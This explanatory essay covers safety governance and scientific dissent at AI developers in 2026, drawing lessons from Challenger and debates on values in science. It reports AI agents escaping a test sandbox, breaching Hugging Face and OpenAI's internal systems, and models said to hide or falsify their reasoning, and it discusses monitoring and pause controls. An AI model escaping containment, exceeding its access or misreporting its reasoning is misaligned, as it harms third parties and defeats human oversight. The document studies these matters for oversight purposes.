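# Scientific dissent inside AI companies and the authority of safety staff over executives

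## Who does safety work in an AI company, and what do they dispute with executives?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety staff to test those models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. Some are scientists, and others work on policy or manage programmes. Safety staff mostly advise, while executives decide what the company trains, releases and tells the public. A board of directors oversees the executives.

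The two groups can disagree about facts. A researcher may have test results that count against a planned release, or may think that a chief executive has claimed more for a safeguard than tests have shown. The executive may reply that the tests are poor, or that they are sound and the remaining risk is acceptable. By October 2026, such arguments had become public at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a small group of sought-after researchers who challenged their executives and helped change company policy. That same week, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, for reasons the two sides dispute.

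### Who does what

Capability researchers work to make models stronger. They design the training and measure progress in skills such as coding and mathematics, so they are often the first to see a new ability. Safety researchers study how a model uses its abilities in ways nobody intended, and whether people could notice and stop it. The two groups' work overlaps, since a test of hacking skill interests both. Policy staff work out the company's position on legislation and deal with governments. Programme staff keep the safety work running, and disputes affect them too. Of the three people OpenAI dismissed, two were researchers and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

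As OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki is both a researcher and a senior officer of the company. In November 2026 he proposed that all developers commit to limits on how powerful their models may become until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He named neither a starting limit nor a date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, endorsed the proposal within days.

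Senior safety managers are in a similar double position. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for testing models and guarding against severe harm, gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on whether to deploy a model and how much remaining risk to accept. The board works mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025). According to the campaign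 group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it a condition of OpenAI's restructuring that directors consider only the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions.

### One model from training to release

These groups worked in turn on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

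During training, capability researchers run the process and safety staff watch how the model behaves. Safety documentation for this stage is still new. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company said it was still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though Astra had already been released.

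The first formal evidence comes from automated evaluations. OpenAI staff decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability, then run the evaluations and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can ask for more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour or a laboratory study by an outside evaluator. OpenAI asks for a judgement based on all the available evidence, not on a score alone.

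OpenAI took more than three weeks to make that judgement about Astra. On 7 August, after several days of internal evaluations and on the advice of experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework. On 1 September, with more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

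Employees use a model for practical work before customers do, and a capable model can do damage from inside the company at that stage. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which determinations are reviewed or overseen.

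Before release, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The company then gives the public its own account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra reported that the model met the Critical threshold and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Monitoring and investigations of serious incidents provide further evidence afterwards, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists both among the sources for its risk assessments.

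These rules are in motion. The framework text dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting it.

### The Hugging Face incident

One of the two events behind that rewrite was a break-in at Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that existed only inside OpenAI played the largest part.

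*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes those warnings, based on OpenAI's technical report. About a month before the first formal alert, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

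During the intrusion, from 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The company said the incident affected no OpenAI customer data, products or services. But Sabin reported that agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

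OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It had also not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since required a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which uses roughly 20% more computing.

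In the published sequence of events, on-call staff made the June decision, which does not fit well with the view that executives overruled worried scientists. Later disputes about the incident concern who investigated it and whom they talked to. On 26 August OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside a separate report by METR, an outside research organisation that it had asked to examine the case. Two of the employees dismissed in October had worked on OpenAI's investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR.

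### What they disagree about

Pachocki's admission concerned what a model can do, the most basic kind of disputed claim. Tests rarely settle this question, because a model may fail a task only because the test was weak. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A researcher who thinks the company has underestimated a model can accept every score and still argue that the testers did not try hard enough.

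To judge how dangerous a model's ability is, someone has to assess not only the model's skill but also who could use it, for what, and what obstacles they would face. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The August question of whether Astra's hacking skill had reached the Critical level required this kind of judgment. Two people can agree on how well a model hacks but disagree about whether that skill could lead to severe harm.

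Safety staff and executives also dispute whether safeguards work. Much of the current argument is about monitorability, meaning how far a model's written reasoning lets people detect what it is doing. In October 2026 the three dismissed employees published a letter urging OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its advanced models closely. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Misjudging a model's ability can also lead to mistakes about safeguards. In July, the research model was left unmonitored because its ability had been underestimated.

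Claims about AI's effects on society, such as whether persuasive models distort political debate, are the hardest to test inside a company. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need answers from society at large. A separate governance framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). But a researcher who worries about persuasion has no agreed threshold to cite in the main framework.

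### Dissent, whistleblowing and other objections

In scientific dissent, a staff member disputes a technical claim that the company makes or relies on, giving reasons and evidence that others could check. For example, a researcher might repeat a test and find that a safeguard fails one time in ten, where the company has reported one in a thousand. She is dissenting whether she tells her manager quietly or resigns over it.

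Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. The clearest cases involve lawbreaking and may involve no scientific disagreement, as when an employee tells a regulator that the company hid an accident it was legally required to report. A company can also be badly wrong about its model without breaking any law. Breaches of a company's own rules fall somewhere between these cases. OpenAI lets any employee report suspected violations of its framework through an internal policy on raising concerns.

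An ethical objection to a contract concerns how a model will be used and who the customer is. Curi reported that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts in 2026 to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An employee who will not help build weapons would still refuse if tests showed that the model worked perfectly.

Many of the other disputes are ordinary disagreements over strategy. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Those researchers may have been right, but whether to make a political donation is not a scientific question, and technical expertise gives nobody special authority to answer it.

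Real cases seldom fit one category. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed at the company endorsed his concerns. Such criticism usually combines a factual claim, that the safeguards are inadequate, with a moral one about how the company ought to behave. The October letter at OpenAI was also mixed. It discussed monitoring, a technical matter, and asked the company to keep its commitment to outside auditors and protect an open culture. An executive could reasonably accept one part of such a letter and reject another.

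### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Once a company has released a model, outside researchers can test it and publish what they find. Before then, while the company is deciding whether to release it, only employees and any assessors the company admits can examine it. The public could not have tested the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, for example. Even employees do not see everything; OpenAI lets them request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

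The gap between what insiders and outsiders can see seems to have grown. Mills (November 2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that OpenAI and Anthropic held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of her sources said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, a large number for a news report, but readers can't check the sources or the models. On the record, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

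Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians anywhere can check a proof, but they can't check how the model behaves in a safety test unless Anthropic gives them access.

Some people at both companies now debate whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. It would also be harder to check, because outside researchers would have no released version to test.

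## How does scientific authority differ from executive authority and company messaging?

Outsiders can rarely test an unreleased model, so most of what they know about it comes from statements by people inside the company. Those statements carry different kinds of authority. A finding is a claim that evidence could show to be false, such as a claim about how often a model breaks a rule. A decision is a choice that someone can make because of their position, such as whether to release the model. A message is a statement worded for its effect on an audience, such as customers or legislators.

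Scientific authority rests on evidence, so the chief executive's agreement doesn't make a finding more true, and a junior researcher with better data can overturn it. Executive decisions bind the staff, even when they are bad, until someone with the power to reverse them does so. Company messaging can leave readers with a false impression even when every word is true. The three can overlap in a single sentence. For example, "The model is safe enough to release" contains an estimate of the risk and a judgement about how much risk to accept, and in a press release it is also meant to reassure.

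### Three violations in 1,000 runs

Suppose a safety researcher runs an AI agent 1,000 times on office tasks during which it must not open certain files, and it opens them in three of the runs. The observed rate is 0.3%. Another thousand runs would probably give a slightly different count, so she also reports a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%. If the true rate were 0.06%, three or more violations would occur in only about one in forty such tests, and three or fewer would be about as rare if the true rate were 0.9%.

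The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It is valid only if the runs are independent and resemble the work customers will give the agent. If customers set longer tasks, or if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the rate in real use could lie far outside the interval. The researcher can therefore claim a rate of about 0.3% on these tasks, provided she states the interval and these conditions. She cannot determine from her data whether 0.3% is acceptable.

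The executive decides whether the company should tolerate a 0.3% violation rate. If customers will run a million such tasks a day, that rate means about 3,000 violations a day, though the interval runs from about 600 to 9,000. The decision depends on what is in the files, who would be harmed and the consequences of a delay. The executive might release the agent, keep it away from sensitive files or pay for another 10,000 runs. Releasing the agent against the researcher's advice would not show that she was wrong, and announcing a lower rate would not change the actual one.

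A press officer might write that the agent "respected file restrictions in 99.7% of tests". That is true, but few readers would realize that it means 3,000 violations a day. "Violations are extremely rare" gives readers nothing to check, and "Your files stay private" contradicts the test results.

### The management hat

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from both sides.

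No shuttle had flown with its seals colder than 53 °F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26 °F. After the 53-degree flight, a year earlier, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. He argued that cold would harden the rubber and slow its sealing. In *Telecon Meeting*, his account of the evening's conference call, Boisjoly wrote that the memory of that inspection drove him to act. But his evidence had gaps. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 °F, and when asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't and knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness".

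Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch below 53 °F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation.

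Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. If Lund had returned to the call and said that the engineers still objected but Thiokol would accept the risk, everyone would have known that this was a management decision. Instead, the managers presented their decision as an engineering finding. They drew up a technical rationale for launching, and another vice president, Joseph Kilminster, read it to NASA. Boisjoly disagreed with parts of it.

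Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. Because the data were incomplete, the usual rule led to "don't launch" and the reversed rule led to "launch", so whoever set the burden of proof had in effect made the decision.

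NASA's officials rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986). Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts that left some differences to be settled by judgement. The managers had some grounds for this view, since the link with temperature was uncertain and O-rings with deep cuts had still sealed in tests. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, still defended the launch process after the hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* (1986). But even if the managers' reading of the data was reasonable, the process failed because the officials with the authority to accept the risk gave final approval without knowing that the engineers had objected. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at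 Lucas's centre, testified that he had chosen not to tell them.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. His appendix to the report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), gives a range of answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

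Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If each flight carried a 1 in 100 risk, as the engineers estimated, the chance that all 25 would succeed was 0.99^25, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one loss. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss was about 0.025%, so the accident was almost 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure. A single loss does not establish the true rate, which at 95% confidence could have been anything from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, but it makes management's figure very hard to believe.

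There was reason to doubt NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 before the accident. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that careful inspection and selection of parts might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. To support its figure from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 document, NASA wrote that the probability of success on crewed flights was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

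Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the risk. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300 and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Management's estimate was again the lowest, at 1 in 100,000, but engineers could be too optimistic as well, and Rocketdyne's were judging their own company's product. Feynman could not tell whether managers had exaggerated to secure government funds or had sincerely believed their figure. He ended by warning that "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled."

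### Can scientists leave values to the executives?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot deal only in facts and leave every question of value to their superiors. He reasoned that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Since the badness of a mistake is an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

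In the invented test, the researcher chose a 95% interval because that is the custom, and its upper end of 0.9% would let the company claim a rate below 1%. Had she chosen 99% confidence, the interval would have run from about 0.03% to 1.1%, and the company could not have made that claim. She could not have chosen the level from the data alone. If the files held medical records, she would have had good reason to choose the 99% level.

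Rudner's argument assumes that evidence is never complete and that scientists accept hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the second assumption. Suppose that tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. A scientist who accepts the batch as virus-free would then be making the wrong decision for the doctor. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh it against what they stand to lose.

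Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 98% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that his view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it does not match how scientists write. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability.

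### Declaring a threshold crossed

Jeffrey's reply works well for the 0.3% rate, which different customers can weigh for themselves. It seems to work less well when a company's safety framework requires someone to declare whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the company can't respond to a 30% probability by applying 30% of the extra security.

His approach still lets the company divide the work. The scientists estimate *p*, the probability that the model is over the threshold. The executives or the board answer for *M*, how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model, and *F*, how bad a false alarm would be. Treating the model as dangerous is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 in 20, so the company should treat the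 model as over the threshold even if its scientists think there is a 90% chance that it is not.

A declaration made this way is a decision and should be worded as one. OpenAI did this clearly in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It explained how far the evidence went without claiming that the model had reached that level, and it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below it. Thiokol's managers had instead left the burden on showing that the launch was unsafe.

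But the scientists may be unable to give a probability *p*. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians thought no numerical probability could be justified in a large class of cases, and Boisjoly had none to give the night before the launch. A rule that admitted only numbers would have excluded his warning. An organisation can decide in advance what happens when nobody can produce a number, as under the old practice of proving readiness.

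Defining the threshold also involves value judgements. Feynman found that the Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. At NASA, where inspectors kept finding cracks, people came to argue that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. In AI testing, someone must also decide what counts as a violation and how hard testers should try to provoke one. Staff who make those choices affect the result before anyone calculates a probability. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, a later defence of Rudner's conclusion, argues that scientific advisers cannot avoid value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they must report their results.

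Rudner's argument therefore weakens any claim that safety staff are neutral and that executives should simply obey them, but it gives executives no authority over the evidence. If a researcher sets a strict standard of proof because a mistake could kill people, an executive may fairly say the standard is too strict, but may not report that the model met it when it didn't.

### Two chief scientists

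Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a chief scientist's public statement rests on evidence or on the authority of the position. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was Meta's chief AI scientist while the company built its Llama language models. Citing the Financial Times, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune in November that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start his own company. In a later interview with the Financial Times, which The Decoder summarised, LeCun called language models a "dead end" and spoke of his "integrity as a scientist".

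He also said that the test scores Meta published with Llama 4 in April 2025 "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, which reposted part of the interview, quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Each score could then be accurate for some version of Llama 4, but together the scores would mislead readers who assumed they described a single model.

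This charge does not depend on LeCun's word, because the problem came to light almost immediately after the release. His word alone would be modest evidence, since he had little role in the later Llama work and was leaving to run his own company. His "dead end" remark is a forecast about a whole line of research, so no audit of Meta's records could confirm it.

At OpenAI, Pachocki takes nearly the opposite view of language models. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 essay that includes his proposal for industry-wide limits, that surprising new abilities come mainly from training models to predict text better. He cited internal measurements of log-perplexity, a score that falls as prediction improves. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as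 is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means average uncertainty about the next fragment of text shrank from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses in the measure, including that written step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from something else. He also doubted that better prediction had caused the leap in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at once. The figures show that the score and some abilities improved together, but that isn't enough to support Pachocki's argument.

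The essay moves from findings to forecasts and then to a proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Measurements alone cannot establish that developers should accept the limits he proposes, because that also depends on how one weighs the dangers against the benefits of going faster. He mostly writes "I believe" and "I propose", but he speaks for the company once, when he writes "We at OpenAI hope".

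Mills reported that Sam Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". His praise suggests that the proposal suited the company's leadership. Publishing it put OpenAI at a disadvantage by showing competitors where the company stood, but common limits would restrain those competitors too. None of this shows whether the measurements are right. Likewise, LeCun's break with Meta doesn't show that he is right about language models, since scientists can have good or bad reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with their employers.

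### Checking a statement

Readers who cannot see the underlying data can still ask whether the author could have reported the opposite. The range safety officer's count of rocket failures could have come out at 1 in 1,000. NASA's claim of "necessarily very close to 1.0" ruled out a bad result in advance, so it was weak evidence. It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done if Pachocki's measurements had undercut his proposal, because that depends on who controls publication. Admitting weaknesses counts in his favour, because someone writing only for effect would have had reason to leave them out.

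Whether other people can check the claim also matters. Pachocki's scores come from a test on OpenAI's internal code, which most outsiders cannot obtain. Microsoft had access and, with OpenAI's permission, reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base model, according to Mowshowitz. This shows that a second company can use the same test, but it does not confirm OpenAI's scores for its own models. Most developers also split text into fragments differently, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* (2026) explains that scores are comparable only when the test data and the method of splitting are the same. Even confirming a score would not settle the larger argument, because researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model accurate, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) reported.

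Finally, a reader can ask who approved the wording and whether the testers would sign it. An executive's approval is a reason to look for the original counts and any objections that were left out, though it does not make the wording false. At Thiokol, the managers approved the final chart. Boisjoly, whose evidence the managers were supposed to weigh in it, heard Kilminster read it over the telephone and did not see it until the next day.

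## Who decides on training and release, and can safety staff refuse?

The officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know that the contractor's engineers had objected. A safety framework can guard against that failure by specifying in advance who gathers the evidence, who recommends, who decides and who must be told about a disagreement. At OpenAI, safety staff can recommend against releasing a model, but the chief executive can release it anyway, and only the board and its Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also expected staff to pause a training run or test when they cannot rule out that a serious alarm is real. Anthropic went further and gave one senior officer a share in the final decision.

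An ordinary researcher has no such power at either company. She can refuse a piece of work, at some risk to her job, but her managers can give it to someone else.

### Five degrees of power

Committees with similar names can have very different powers. This scale runs from the weakest to the strongest:

1. To be informed: the body receives the evidence or learns of the decision, perhaps only afterwards.
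2. To advise: it gives an opinion before the decision, which the decision-maker may ignore.
3. To require a written answer: the decision-maker may still go ahead, but must first explain why in writing.
4. To delay: it can hold up the decision for a set time or until someone meets a condition.
5. To block: the company cannot go ahead without its consent.

The verb in a framework is usually the best guide to how much authority a group has. A group that "recommends" is advising, while one that must "approve" can block a decision. "Review" and "oversee" are less clear, because a committee can review a decision without being able to change it. Influence in practice can also differ from formal power, since a chief executive may always follow a trusted adviser, and a board may never use its veto.

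### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Even the question of who gathers the evidence at OpenAI is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter, because in it OpenAI assigned test development only to "our team", so the company can reorganise its testers without changing its published rules.

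The testers' results go to the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and chair to one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. In 2025 OpenAI brought all its safety governance under this group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the company chose short terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. The short terms also let the chief executive remove an awkward member within a year by not reappointing them.

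The group has most power over the analysis. It "reviews and approves" OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers an unclear case and whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

The group's role in release decisions is advisory. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Leadership can then "approve or reject" them.

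The group can request more evidence, but its role is only advisory on the scale above because it cannot use such requests to delay a decision. OpenAI has stated that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

If the group finds the safeguards for a new model too weak but the chief executive thinks they are good enough, the framework can be read in two ways. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it makes the group responsible for assessing whether they have. On a strict reading, releasing the model would break that promise. But OpenAI also gives leadership "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", which suggests that the chief executive's judgement can replace the group's. OpenAI probably intended the second reading, which makes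 the promise much weaker than it sounds.

The rules on record-keeping are incomplete too. OpenAI must document the reports the group receives and the group's "decision and reasoning", but it need not record minority opinions. If the chair settled a split among the members, the record and the summary that employees may request could both show one recommendation and no dissent. The group must give leadership its reasons, but leadership need not reply in writing. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its own reasoning, which it may redact or summarise, but does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

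OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that all three bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety". Neither of OpenAI's two published frameworks mentions the council, so it is unclear what power, if any, it has over training and release.

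### The attorneys general's conditions

The Safety and Security Committee's formal power has grown. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said the committee would be "given visibility into processes" and could review decisions and require reports from leadership, but OpenAI reserved the power to "reverse a decision" for the full board. This was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statement that the committee could delay a release.

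The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the position of OpenAI's safety committee when they allowed the company to restructure in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. The two states obtained 20 concessions, set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Under these terms, the committee stays inside the nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. Not For Private Gain confirms that the committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. Under Delaware's statement, it can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

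The committee can therefore block a release, which is the highest grade on the scale. Whether it can also stop training is less clear. According to Not For Private Gain, it has a right of approval over company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets that phrase. The right would seem to cover a decision to begin a dangerous training run, but it might not cover a decision to give a model more computing power, even if that made the model dangerous.

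The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. A request is weaker than an order, but a company has good reason to comply if it knows an order could follow.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is equipped to use its powers independently. The members work part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but almost all the same people sit on both boards. Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The agreements required OpenAI to name a second such director within a year, and it had not done so ten months after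 the restructuring.

A lack of staff matters more for a committee with a veto than it might for an advisory one. To halt a release, the members must learn that something is wrong, and they depend largely on the company's executives and employees to tell them. The campaigners did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face incident. They also acknowledged that much of the relevant evidence was not public, so the committee may be more active than it appears.

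### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Besides release, the Preparedness Framework covers AI agents used only inside OpenAI if they substantially extend what models can do, and it requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level. OpenAI's rule for a model with Critical hacking ability was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

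Astra reached that point first. In August 2026 OpenAI listed stricter controls for the model, including isolated testing and tighter limits on its network access, and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September, it still had not updated the framework. Not For Private Gain accused the company of improvising safeguards it should have written down beforehand.

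OpenAI could argue in its defence that the rule required it to specify the safeguards, and it did specify some in August. But the rule did not establish who had to approve the new standard or require its publication. The people who wanted development to continue could help write the conditions for continuing it, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to stop them.

OpenAI announced its wider changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. It now required stronger isolation for code written by models and more evidence throughout training that a model behaved as intended.

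OpenAI also introduced a rule that gives staff some power to stop work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them "to pause the activity".

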